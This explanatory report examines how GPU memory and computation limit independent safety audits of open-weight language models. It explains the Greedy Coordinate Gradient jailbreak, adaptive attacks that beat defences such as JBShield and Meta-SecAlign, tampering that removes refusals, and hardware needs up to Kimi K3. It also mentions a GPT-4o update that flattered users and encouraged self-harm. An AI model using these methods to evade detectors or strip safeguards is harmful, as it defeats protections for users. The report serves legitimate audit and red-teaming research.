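# How computing costs affect who can test open AI models for safety

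## What is a gradient-based attack, and why do auditors run them?

A gradient-based attack on a language model is an automated search for text that makes the model produce something its developer trained it to refuse. The search uses calculations from inside the model, so whoever runs it needs a copy of the model and a computer with enough memory to hold it. Researchers run these attacks to test how well a model's safeguards work. Their work counts as an independent audit when they neither built the model nor answer to its developer.

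The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, also called weights, and anyone may download and run them. The weights determine how the model generates its outputs, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) avoids the looser term "open source" for most such models because the release leaves out the training data and the training code.

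Developers cannot recall an open-weight model once they have released it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, which ran on servers it controlled, after outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with over 3 million downloads a month.

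### Forward passes, backward passes and memory

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation. The model computes these probabilities by running the sequence through a stack of layers. Each layer combines its input with its own parameters and passes the result to the next. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and the intermediate results are called activations.

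A backward pass starts from a number that depends on the model's output, such as the probability of a particular answer, and works back through the layers to find how much that number would change if each part of the input changed slightly. These rates of change make up the gradient. In training, developers use the same procedure to compute gradients for the model's parameters, then use those gradients to adjust the parameters. In a gradient-based attack, the attacker uses gradients to adjust the input text and leaves the parameters unchanged.

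Both passes normally run on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many multiplications at once but have limited fast memory of their own. The parameters have to fit into that memory, across several GPUs if necessary. During a forward pass, the software can discard a layer's activations once the next layer has used them. A backward pass needs many of them again, so the software has to keep them. This is the main reason a backward pass often takes two to four times as much GPU memory as a forward pass, according to *FlashRT* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on reducing the computing resources such attacks need.

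### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Most current attacks of this type descend from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues published in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). *Claudini* (2026) counts more than thirty descendants. The tester takes a request that the model refuses and searches for a short run of extra tokens that makes the model comply when added to the end of the request.

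Such a search needs a measure of progress, and the visible answers do not supply one, since a refusal looks much the same whether the attack came close or not. The probabilities are more informative. The model assigns some probability, however tiny, to every possible answer, including one that begins by agreeing to the request. GCG tries to raise that probability. Formally, it minimises this quantity, called the loss:

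$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n})$$

Here $x_{1:n}$ is the $n$ input tokens, including the extra ones, and $x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}$ is the target, the $H$ tokens that the tester wants the model to produce next. The term $p(\cdot \mid \cdot)$ is the probability that the model assigns to this target after this input. It equals the product of the probabilities of each target token given all the tokens before it. The negative logarithm turns a probability close to 1 into a loss close to zero, and a very small probability into a large loss.

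Suppose the target has three tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Their product is 0.01 and the loss, with natural logarithms, is about 4.6. If a change in the input raises the last probability from 0.1 to 0.4, the product rises to 0.04 and the loss falls to about 3.2. The model might still refuse, but the tester knows the change helped.

Zou and colleagues used only the opening of a compliant answer as the target. A model can comply in many ways, so requiring one specific full answer would make the search needlessly hard. They also found that a model that starts to comply tends to continue.

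The harder problem is that text comes in discrete units. Someone attacking an image classifier can make a pixel slightly brighter and follow the gradient in small steps, but there is no token halfway between two words. *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a plain-language account of the method by Zou, Wang and colleagues, gives the vocabulary size of models like Llama, Meta's open-weight family, as about 32,000 tokens. If an attacker adds ten tokens to the prompt, there are about 320,000 ways to swap one of them, far too many to try at every step.

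GCG gets around this in two stages. First, it runs a backward pass that treats tokens as if they could be blended. This estimates how much the loss would fall if the token at each position were swapped for each other token in the vocabulary, and the program keeps a shortlist of the most promising swaps. The estimates are often wrong because they come from a linear approximation, which works best for small changes, and swapping a token is a large change. So in the second stage, the program draws a batch of candidates from the shortlist, runs a forward pass on each to compute its true loss, and keeps the best. It then repeats both stages from the improved text.

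The backward pass determines peak memory use, while the many forward passes in each cycle account for by far the largest share of the computation.

The first experiments already showed how much the quality of the search matters. Zou and colleagues compared GCG with AutoPrompt, an older method that is nearly identical except that it chooses one position before looking for a swap. They gave both methods the same number of candidates per step. When the goal was to make Llama-2-7B-Chat output an exact harmful string, AutoPrompt succeeded in 3% of cases, so testing with it alone would have made the model look nearly immune, but GCG succeeded in 57%.

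### Changing the input or changing the model

GCG alters only the model's input, but someone who has the weights can also alter the model itself, which researchers call tampering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the usual methods: fine-tuning (further training on new examples) for harmful uses, undoing earlier safety training, or deleting the code that blocks harmful requests. Tampering is cheap. Casper and colleagues note that even when a safeguard survives thousands of steps of fine-tuning, an attacker may need only minutes and tens of dollars to run more.

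Although refusals can be trained away, auditors still look for inputs that get past them, mainly because many attackers never touch the weights. Companies build services on open-weight models, and the users of those services control only the text they type. In a prompt injection, the attacker controls only instructions planted in a web page or document that the model processes for someone else. Open-weight models such as Meta-SecAlign are designed specifically to resist prompt injection, and auditors test them by attacking their inputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that attackers may be able to use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

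Testers can't try every possible input, so the worst behaviour they find with input attacks is only a lower bound on the worst the model can do. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) makes this point and recommends tampering tests alongside input attacks. A thorough audit of an open-weight model would include both. Tampering tests that fine-tune the model also need backward passes, so adding them doesn't reduce the memory an audit needs.

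### White-box and black-box access

The attacks a tester can run depend on their access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to send inputs and examine the outputs. White-box access also includes the model's weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune it. Grey-box access lies in between, and a common form reveals next-token probabilities but not gradients. GCG needs white-box access because it uses the model's gradients.

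Publishing a model's weights gives everyone white-box access in principle, but testers only get that access in practice if they run the model on hardware they control. Many companies offer hosted endpoints, which are a cheap and convenient way to query open-weight models over the internet, but an ordinary endpoint returns only text and sometimes probabilities. An open-weight model is therefore a black box for most purposes to researchers who cannot afford to run it themselves.

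Casper and colleagues argue in a 2024 paper that this is a real loss, even when the public will only have black-box access to the system. White-box methods compute directly what many black-box methods estimate slowly through repeated queries. They also find different failures. Gradient searches often produce gibberish-looking strings that no human tester would think to type and that a black-box search would be very unlikely to find.

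### Why the attack has to fit the defence

The case for attacks that need a lot of computing is that simpler tests can reveal almost nothing about a safeguard. In November 2026, for example, the research organisation FAR.AI put harmful requests to Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3% of them when asked directly, and with up to 99.4% under a slightly stronger but still very simple test.

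The broadest evidence comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 published defences. Most had reported attack success rates near zero. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attack gets the forbidden output, as scored by a stated judge. The original evaluations had mostly replayed old attack prompts, or run a generic method such as GCG with little computing and without adapting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues tailored their attacks to each defence and used far more computing. They checked their successes by hand because automatic judges are easy to fool. Most of the 12 defences failed more than 90% of the time, and the attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign rose from 2% on a fixed set of attacks to 96%.

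Attackers can tailor an attack to a particular defence by changing the loss. JBShield is a detector that inspects a model's activations and blocks a prompt when it finds signals of both toxic content and a jailbreak, which is an attempt to get around the safety training. In some settings, GCG-based attacks had a reported success rate of 0% against it. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, rewrote the GCG loss so that the search also lowered the detector's score. Across five configurations on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, their attack succeeded 46.2% of the time on average, and 53.4% in the strongest configuration. Optimising against the detector this directly requires access to the model's activations.

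Derya and Sunar then built a replacement defence that compares activations across several layers, and attacked it themselves with full knowledge of how it worked. The best attack succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computing. The result is encouraging, although it comes from the people who designed the defence. For auditors, it means that testing costs more as safeguards improve. A cheap attack that doesn't need a cluster of GPUs is enough to show that a defence is bad. To support the claim that a defence is good, the tester has to fail to break it after trying about as hard as a determined attacker would.

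Nasr and colleagues follow the custom in computer security of assuming that an attacker has plenty of computing power. They would not call a defence secure if a cluster of GPUs could overcome it in a day, a possibility that a tester with one GPU cannot rule out.

Some developers now report attacks that defeat their own defences. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) presents a detector for unsafe inputs and an adaptive attack on it. The attack succeeded on 98% of 50 harmful behaviours with one model and 94% with another, and the detector flagged none of them.

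It is less clear that the strong attack has to be gradient-based. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on the text, namely reinforcement learning, automated search, and human attackers. On a subset of their tests, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while participants in a public competition collectively succeeded on all of them. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) favors training a separate attacker model, on the grounds that GCG and similar attacks need white-box access and are generally inefficient.

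These objections are strong, and an auditor who ran only GCG would do a poor job. But gradients did work in some cases. The gradient attack of Nasr and colleagues reached 96% against one defence, close to the 98% of their reinforcement-learning attack, and JBShield shows how useful gradients are when a defence depends on activations. The alternatives also take work, since someone has to train the attacker model or recruit the competitors (Nasr and colleagues had more than 500). Still, much of the argument about computing and audits depends on whether black-box attacks are as good against every kind of defence. If they are, an auditor could rent access to a hosted endpoint, and the memory problem would mostly go away.

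Tse and colleagues count a "broader evaluator pool" among the benefits of releasing model weights, because civil society, regulators and researchers can all examine the model. They also note that serving and fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing and expertise, which they find somewhat reassuring because it limits the misuse they have in mind to well-resourced actors. For now, the same requirements also limit who can evaluate these models. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026), which studied a variation on GCG, tested five models, all with about 7 billion parameters. Government institutes can afford to test larger models, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), which the British and American institutes published in July 2026, measured what the model can do in cyberattacks, not whether its safeguards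 hold. If only a few well-equipped groups can run gradient-based attacks on the largest models, it is unclear who will check the models that everyone can download.

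## How much memory and computation does one attack need?

A gradient-based attack needs enough GPU memory to run at all and enough computation to finish. These two requirements limit testers in different ways. Testers can estimate both fairly well from a few published facts about a model, such as its parameter count and number of layers.

### What takes up the memory

The largest item is usually the weights. They occupy

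$$M_{\text{weights}} = P \times b$$

bytes, where $P$ is the number of parameters and $b$ is the number of bytes for each. Many developers publish weights in a 16-bit format, which is two bytes per parameter. A model with 8 billion parameters then takes 16 GB and one with 70 billion takes 140 GB. For comparison, Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre GPU, usually has 80 GB.

A backward pass adds the activations that the software has kept from the forward pass. Qi, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism*, estimate their size for the transformer, the architecture of almost all current language models. For a single input, one layer needs about

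$$M_{\text{act}} = n\,(34h + 5an)$$

bytes. Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the input, $h$ is the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside the model), and $a$ is the number of attention heads, the units that relate each token to the tokens before it. The first term grows in proportion to the length of the input. The second grows with the square of the length, because attention works on pairs of tokens, though current attention software avoids storing most of it.

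Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and 32 attention heads. For an input of 230 tokens, the formula gives about 40 MB of activations per layer, or 1.3 GB for the whole model. These figures are rough because Llama's layers differ somewhat from the ones Qi and colleagues considered, but for short inputs the activations clearly take much less memory than the 16 GB of weights.

The key-value cache also takes space. For every token, each attention layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which later tokens use. A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it. In a GCG attack, everything that comes before the attacker's tokens is therefore the same for every candidate, and the software can compute those keys and values once and reuse them. The cache takes

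$$M_{\text{cache}} = 2\,\ell\,k\,b\,n$$

bytes, where $\ell$ is the number of layers and $k$ is the number of values in one key. For Llama 3.1 8B this comes to 0.13 MB per token, or 30 MB for 230 tokens. That is trivial for one input. It is less trivial when the software gives each of 512 candidates its own copy, which takes 15 GB.

GCG programs test candidates in large batches because GPUs work most efficiently on many inputs at once. Besides the caches, each batch needs memory for the model's output scores. At each position, the model produces one score for every token in its vocabulary, and Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, four times that of the older Llama models. If the software keeps 32-bit scores for 42 positions in each of 512 candidates, they take up another 11 GB.

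The gradient calculation and the candidate tests take turns, so the attack needs room only for whichever is larger:

$$M_{\text{peak}} \approx M_{\text{weights}} + \max\left(M_{\text{backward}},\; B \times M_{\text{candidate}}\right)$$

where $B$ is the number of candidates the program tests at the same time. In the example, 512 short candidates together need about 26 GB and the backward pass needs only a few. But the tester chooses $B$. A program can test 512 candidates in eight groups of 64 and pick the same winner, at the price of a somewhat slower step. A backward pass on one input has no such easy division. It therefore sets the least memory with which the attack can run, and once the inputs are long or the groups small, it sets the actual peak as well. Wang and colleagues, who tested one candidate at a time on long documents, found exactly that.

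Measurements on short inputs agree with this rough budget. *TAO-Attack* (2026) introduces a descendant of GCG and reports that it uses 35 to 36 GB of memory at peak, compared with 33 GB for an earlier variant. Most of the models in its experiments had about 7 billion parameters, and their weights take about 14 GB at 16 bits. A large batch of candidates would need roughly the remaining 20 GB.

Some attacks need enough memory for two models at once, the model being attacked and the judge that scores its answers, which is usually a language model too. If the judge is used only at the end, the tester can unload the attacked model first. Some newer attacks use the judge throughout the search, so both models have to stay loaded. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes attacks of this kind, and for one of them it uses a 7-billion-parameter judge instead of its usual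 13-billion-parameter one because the GPU had only 80 GB of memory.

### Why training the same model takes much more

Training also runs forward and backward passes, so an attack might seem to need as much memory as training. It needs far less, and the reason lies in what a backward pass computes at each layer. A layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$ to get $z = Wx$, and then applies a simple nonlinear function. On the way back, the software already knows how the loss $L$ changes with $z$, written $\nabla_z L$. *OptPipe* (2025), another paper on training across GPUs, sets out the two things it can do with this:

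$$\nabla_x L = W^{\top}\,\nabla_z L \qquad\qquad \nabla_W L = \nabla_z L\; x^{\top}$$

The left-hand product shows how the loss changes with the layer's input. The software passes it to the layer below and repeats the calculation there, until the gradient reaches the tokens. The right-hand product shows how the loss changes with the layer's weights, and is needed only for training. *ZeroPP* (2024) points out that software can separate the two calculations, since the input gradient requires the layer's weights and the weight gradient requires its stored input.

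GCG doesn't change the model's weights, so it can skip computing their gradients, which saves one number per parameter. It also needs no optimizer, the part of a training program that uses those gradients to update the weights. The usual optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for every parameter, and training programs commonly add a more precise copy of the weights. In a typical set-up, the weights take two bytes per parameter, the gradients take two more, and the averages and precise copy together take twelve. At 16 bytes per parameter, fully training an 8-billion-parameter model takes 128 GB before counting activations, and a 70-billion-parameter model takes 1,120 GB. Of this, the attack needs only the weights, which take 16 GB for the smaller model and 140 GB for the larger one.

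Skipping the weight gradients also saves some activation memory. A program that marks the weights as fixed no longer has to keep $x$ for the right-hand product, although the nonlinear functions and the attention calculation still need stored values. The formula from Qi and colleagues describes training, so it overstates the activation memory an attack needs. Attack code does not always skip these gradients. Wang and colleagues list parameter gradients among the things that fill memory during a backward pass, and a program that fails to switch them off will compute them unnecessarily.

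Auditors who also test for tampering need more memory than an input attack requires if they fine-tune all of a model's weights. Training only a small set of added parameters and freezing the rest brings the memory requirement much closer to that of an input attack.

### Counting the operations

Each parameter in a matrix is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, or two FLOPs. A forward pass therefore takes about $2N$ FLOPs per token, where $N$ is the number of parameters the model uses for that token. $N$ usually excludes the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers, because looking up a row takes no arithmetic.

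Qi and colleagues give the full FLOP count for one layer of width $h$ and an input of $n$ tokens. A forward pass takes $nh(24h + 4n)$ FLOPs, the backward pass to the inputs takes $nh(24h + 8n)$, and the weight gradients take $nh \times 24h$. Their standard layer has $12h^2$ parameters, so the $24h$ in each expression is the same two FLOPs per parameter and token. The $4n$ and $8n$ terms come from attention. At a width of 4,096 and a length of 230 tokens, attention adds less than 1% to the forward pass, and a backward pass to the inputs alone takes almost exactly as many FLOPs as the forward pass. A backward pass in training also computes the weight gradients, so it requires twice as many FLOPs as the forward pass.

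One step of GCG then comes to about

$$C_{\text{step}} \approx 2N\,(B\,r + 2n)$$

where $B$ now stands for all the candidates in the step, whether or not the program tests them together, and $r$ is the number of tokens that the model has to process afresh for each. The key-value cache keeps $r$ well below $n$ when the attacker's tokens stand near the end of the input. The term $2n$ covers the forward and backward pass that produce the gradient.

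With hundreds of candidates, $B\,r$ is much larger than $2n$, so testing candidates takes up most of the running time, even though the backward pass needs more memory for each input. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which compares attacks by the computation they use, uses a similar formula with 128 candidates per step. When the paper varied the computation assumed for a backward pass from two to four times that of a forward pass, the total changed by about 1% for large models and by only 5% for a model with half a billion parameters.

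### An attack on an 8-billion-parameter model

*Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) reports that a GCG step on Llama 3.1 8B takes an average of $3.3 \times 10^{14}$ FLOPs, with 512 candidates per step. The paper counts 7.5 billion parameters, so a forward pass takes $1.5 \times 10^{10}$ FLOPs per token. It gives $3.2 \times 10^{12}$ FLOPs for processing a finished prompt once, which implies prompts of about 210 tokens. With a target of some 20 tokens, the whole input is about 230 tokens.

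Working backwards, the total fits if the model recomputes about 42 tokens for each candidate, which is plausible for a short attack text, the few tokens of formatting after it, and the target:

$$1.5 \times 10^{10} \times (512 \times 42 + 2 \times 230) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{14}$$

The candidates account for 98% of this. The original version of GCG runs for 500 steps, twice as many as Beyer and colleagues ran, and 500 steps take

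$$500 \times 3.3 \times 10^{14} = 1.65 \times 10^{17} \text{ FLOPs.}$$

An H100 can in principle do almost $10^{15}$ operations per second at 16 bits, but real programs reach only part of that. At an assumed $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, the attack takes a little under 7 minutes. According to Beyer and colleagues, producing the model's answer at the end accounts for less than 0.01% of the total computation.

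Beyer and colleagues also calculated their FLOPs from token counts and the $2N$ rule, so the formula's match with their figure of $3.3 \times 10^{14}$ is weaker evidence than it seems. (They counted the backward pass at the higher training rate, which hardly changes the total.) *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* provides an independent check by timing ordinary GCG against Llama 3 on one 80 GB H100, also with 512 candidates. Each step took 1.3 seconds, with 0.1 spent on the gradient and 1.2 on the candidates. At that speed, 500 steps take about 11 minutes, so the estimate of 7 minutes is somewhat optimistic but of the right order of magnitude. The gradient takes a larger share of the time, about 8%, than of the FLOPs, probably because a single input does not use the GPU's full capacity.

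Other recent experiments needed similar amounts of computation. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) reports that GCG attacks on 100 requests took 18 to 24 hours per model on an A100, the GPU generation before the H100, or 11 to 14 minutes per request. The three models tested were a Gemma, a Llama and a Qwen. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports using one workstation GPU for all its experiments, including GCG runs of 250 steps for each of about 100 requests, against the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna and other models.

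The time varies a good deal with the software and the target model. *TAO-Attack* reports 5.7 to 7.1 seconds per step, four to five times as long as in the H100 timings, so 500 steps would take between 48 minutes and an hour. Few attacks need all 500 steps, but the search runs longer against a well-defended model before it succeeds or stops. TAO-Attack took 357 steps on average against Llama-2-7B-Chat and only 11 against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

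Stronger attacks also need more computation per step. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* describes a method that has the model write out answers during the search and steers towards those a judge rates as harmful, instead of relying on a fixed opening to the answer. On Llama 3 8B, it raised the success rate of GCG from 35% to 73%, but each step needed 9.4 times as much computation on average. In the worst case, a step took 13.2 seconds, including 8.9 seconds to test the candidates, because each candidate came with up to 128 target tokens instead of 26. At that rate, 500 steps would take 110 minutes.

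Anyone with one good GPU can attack an 8-billion-parameter model. Auditing the model on 100 requests with ordinary GCG takes about 18 hours at the measured speed. A research project needs more computation, because researchers compare methods, repeat runs and try ideas that fail. The main experiments in *Sockpuppetting* used about 450 A100-hours, of which GCG on individual requests took 64.

### The same attack on 70 billion parameters

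The table repeats the estimate for a model with the dimensions of Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a width of 8,192. The input length, number of candidates and assumed speed stay the same.

| | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at 16 bits | 16 GB | 140 GB |
| Activations for the backward pass | 1.3 GB | 6.5 GB |
| Caches for 512 candidates at once | 15 GB | 39 GB |
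| Output scores for 512 candidates at once | 11 GB | 11 GB |
| FLOPs for one step | $3.3 \times 10^{14}$ | $3.1 \times 10^{15}$ |
| FLOPs for 500 steps | $1.65 \times 10^{17}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{18}$ |
| Time at $4 \times 10^{14}$ FLOPs per second | 7 minutes | 64 minutes |

The computation grows about ninefold, in line with the number of parameters, and an hour per attack is still quite manageable. The main obstacle is memory, because a single 80 GB card cannot hold the weights and so could not carry out the 64-minute run alone. If the attack processes candidates in small groups, it needs at least 147 GB, which just fits on two cards. Processing all 512 candidates at once takes about 190 GB, or three cards.

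Qi and colleagues describe the two main ways to split a model across several GPUs. Tensor parallelism divides each large multiplication among the GPUs, which must exchange results at every layer and therefore need fast connections. Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a block of consecutive layers. This requires less communication, but each GPU sits idle while the others work on their blocks. In the simplest version, two GPUs take as long as a single GPU with enough memory would, so the tester pays for twice the GPU-hours. Processing the candidates in small groups keeps both GPUs busier, because the first can start on a new group while the second finishes the previous one.

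Limits on memory and time therefore exclude different people. A tester with a tenth of the computing power can attack a tenth as many requests, or wait ten times as long, and still learn something about the model. A memory limit is closer to a threshold. A tester who is short of memory can test fewer candidates at once and take longer, but even testing one at a time requires enough memory for the weights and one backward pass. Storing part of the model in slower memory can lower this threshold but slows the attack, while compressing the model can lower it but makes the model less faithful to the original.

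Published comparisons of attacks mostly deal with time. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for testing language models, records each attack's forward passes, elapsed time and FLOPs, and it measures finding a prompt separately from sampling answers to it. These measures are sensible for comparing two attacks on the same model, and FLOPs do not depend on the hardware. But none of them measures memory. Attacking a 70-billion-parameter model for 50 steps takes about as many FLOPs as attacking an 8-billion-parameter model for 500, but many more people can do the second because it needs less memory.

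### Long inputs

Everything so far assumes an input of a few hundred tokens. Wang and colleagues consider jailbreak attacks already efficient enough at that length, but prompt injections often appear in long documents.

For Llama 3.1 8B with an input of 32,000 tokens, the first term of the activation formula alone gives 143 GB, and the weights bring that to 159 GB. Wang and colleagues measured 264.1 GB, sixteen times the size of the weights, using nanoGCG, a widely used version of the attack. Part of the gap probably comes from the output scores, which the formula leaves out and which take 16 GB for every 32-bit copy the software makes.

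Combining a long input with a larger model takes even more memory. On a set of questions that each came with 100 retrieved passages, nanoGCG used 84 GB for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, about 68 GB of it for everything other than the weights. Activations grow with the number of layers times the width, and that product is five times as large in the 70-billion-parameter version. That suggests up to 340 GB on top of 140 GB of weights, or some 480 GB in all. Wang and colleagues had four H100s with 96 GB each, 384 GB together, and the attack did not fit, even though they tested only one candidate at a time. Reducing the batch size could not help, because the backward pass had already used up the memory. They then developed a method that needed less memory and did fit.

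Long inputs can also take more time, depending on where the attacker's text is, because the key-value cache covers only the tokens before that text. If the text is in the middle of a 32,000-token document, the model has to recompute 16,000 tokens for every candidate instead of 42. A step with 512 candidates on the 8-billion-parameter model would then take about 5 minutes at the assumed speed, and 500 steps would take 43 hours. Attention would add to these times, since it more than doubles the computation in a forward pass at 32,000 tokens, though it adds very little at 230.

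Wang and colleagues shortened running times by testing at most 10,000 candidates per run, compared with 256,000 in 500 steps of the original GCG. Against the 8-billion-parameter Llama, nanoGCG took between 46 and 61 minutes per attack on three collections of long documents.

Long targets also increase memory use. In *MARAGE*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied attacks on systems that look up private documents and insert them into a model's prompt. The attacker wants the model to repeat those documents word for word, so the target is a whole document, averaging 830 tokens, rather than the short opening that GCG normally targets. They estimate that GCG can need more than 1,000 GB of memory in this setting for a Llama 3 model with only 8 billion parameters, using 512 candidates and targets of over 300 words.

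The candidates, each with its long target, take up most of this memory. For 512 candidates and 830 target tokens, one 32-bit copy of the output scores alone takes 218 GB. The prompt is also long because it contains the same document. Hu and colleagues found that an 80 GB card can process 512 candidates at once when the targets are short, but only 8 to 16 with their long targets.

The figure of 1,000 GB is an extrapolation. Hu and colleagues could not measure anything above 80 GB, so they extended a roughly straight line from the smaller values. The figure also assumes that all 512 candidates are tested at once. A program could test them in 32 groups of 16, using only the memory that 16 require, but each step would take up to 32 times as long. This would add to an existing slowdown, because Hu and colleagues had also switched off caching to save memory, which made the time for producing a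 target grow with roughly the square of its length. They chose to cut GCG to 16 candidates per step instead. The attack then did poorly in their comparison, but with so few candidates it was also much weaker than the original. An auditor who made the same cut would risk overestimating the model's defences.

Their own method, MARAGE, needs only about 48 GB of memory, even for targets of around 600 words. At every step, it uses the gradient to adjust a continuous version of the attack text directly and then moves to the nearest real tokens, so it has no batch of candidates to test.

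### Mixture-of-experts models

The models discussed so far use every parameter to process every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, many of the layers contain separate blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. The parameters in the other experts are not used for that token, so the $N$ in the formula for computation counts only the active parameters. The $P$ in the formula for memory still counts all parameters.

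*Beyond Attack Success Rate* used one of Google's Gemma 4 models as its judge. The model has 26 billion parameters, of which about 4 billion are active for each token. A GCG step against it, with the same 512 candidates and 42 recomputed tokens, would take about $1.8 \times 10^{14}$ FLOPs, roughly half as many as a step against Llama 3.1 8B. But its weights take up 52 GB at 16 bits, more than three times as much memory as Llama's.

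Loading only the active experts doesn't solve the problem, because the router chooses experts again for every token at every layer that has them. A single step of the attack processes more than 21,000 tokens, which together are likely to use nearly every expert in the model. The software could keep the experts in the computer's ordinary memory and copy each one to the GPU when a token needs it, but it would spend much of its time copying. Most of the largest open-weight models, including those with a trillion parameters or more, use this mixture-of-experts design.

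## What does it cost to attack the largest open models?

The largest open-weight models of late 2026 have between one and three trillion parameters. The computation for a single attack on one of them is affordable because the model uses only a small share of its parameters for each token. But the weights can fill one or two of the eight-card servers that cloud companies rent out. A tester has to pay for all of those cards at once, even while they sit idle during a download or a bug fix.

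### How big the models are

Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token, according to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*. Each expert layer has 896 experts, and the router picks 16 for each token.

At 16 bits per parameter, Kimi K3's weights would take 5.6 TB. Moonshot AI published most of them in a 4-bit format called MXFP4, which reduces the download to 1.56 TB. Hyperstack, a company that rents out GPUs, measured this size when it downloaded the files the day after their release (*Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference*, 2026). The total is larger than the 1.4 TB needed for 4 bits per parameter, partly because MXFP4 also stores a one-byte scale for every block of 32 parameters, which adds almost 90 GB. The rest of the difference comes from parts that Moonshot AI kept at higher precision, including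 the attention layers and the output layer, according to *Kimi K3*, a page of technical data from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

The French company Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 4 on 29 October 2026. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model has one trillion parameters and uses 52 billion at a time. Mistral also released a quantized version, with fewer bits per parameter, that runs on four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 cards. Four B200s have 768 GB of memory, so this version must average about six bits per parameter or fewer. An auditor using the unquantized weights would need about 1 TB of memory at 8 bits per parameter, or 2 TB at 16.

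Models a little older or smaller are easier to run. Kimi K2.6, from an earlier generation of Moonshot AI's models, also has about a trillion parameters, but its 4-bit version takes only 594 GB on disk, according to the Bulgarian supercomputing centre Discoverer. Mistral says that Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active, and that the 8-bit version runs on a single server of H200s or B200s. Mistral Small 4 has 119 billion parameters and uses 6.5 billion per token. vLLM is a widely used program for running language models, and its developers' guide, *Mistral Small 4 119B 2603*, splits the model across two cards.

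### Fitting Kimi K3 into memory

The H200 belongs to the same generation of Nvidia cards as the H100 but has 141 GB of memory instead of 80. Dividing K3's weights by the memory of each card gives

$$\frac{1{,}561}{141} \approx 11.1 \qquad\qquad \frac{1{,}561}{80} \approx 19.5$$

so the weights need at least 12 H200s or 20 cards of 80 GB, before any activations. Servers usually hold eight cards, so 12 H200s means two servers.

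Activations add little to this. By the formula used for the Llama models, a backward pass on a 230-token input would add about 8 GB. K3's layers differ considerably from those the formula describes, but even several times 8 GB would be small compared with 1.56 TB. Two H200 servers together have 2,256 GB, which is plenty for an attack on short inputs.

K3's dimensions raise the number of cards further. Tensor parallelism works only if the number of cards divides both K3's 96 attention heads and its width of 7,168, so the number must be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. Twelve H200s therefore won't work, but 16 will. Sixteen 80 GB cards can't hold the weights, so a tester using those needs 32, which means four servers.

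Hyperstack ran K3 on this arrangement. An even split would have put 49 GB of weights on each of the 32 H100s, but the weights took up 59.6 GB per card, probably because the software copies parts of the model to every card. Simple division therefore underestimates the memory needed even for the weights alone. Splitting the model by layers as well, as some later set-ups do, might reduce the number of cards needed to 24.

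Newer cards avoid much of this trouble. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), the easiest way to run the model is on eight B300s or eight of AMD's MI355X cards. Eight B300s have 2,304 GB of memory and fit in one server. Eight B200s have 1,536 GB, which the cloud company Spheron says is about 25 GB too little, so a tester with B200s needs two servers.

All these set-ups are for serving the model, which takes only forward passes. Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more accelerators for serving K3, but that advice is for companies with many users, and an auditor can ignore it. A more serious difference is that an attack also needs backward passes. On H100s and H200s, the serving software expands each block of 4-bit weights to 16 bits during the multiplication and then discards the expanded copy. An attack program needs a routine that does the same during the backward pass. If it expands the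 whole model in advance instead, the weights take up 5.6 TB, and the tester needs at least 40 H200s in five servers.

### From one server to two

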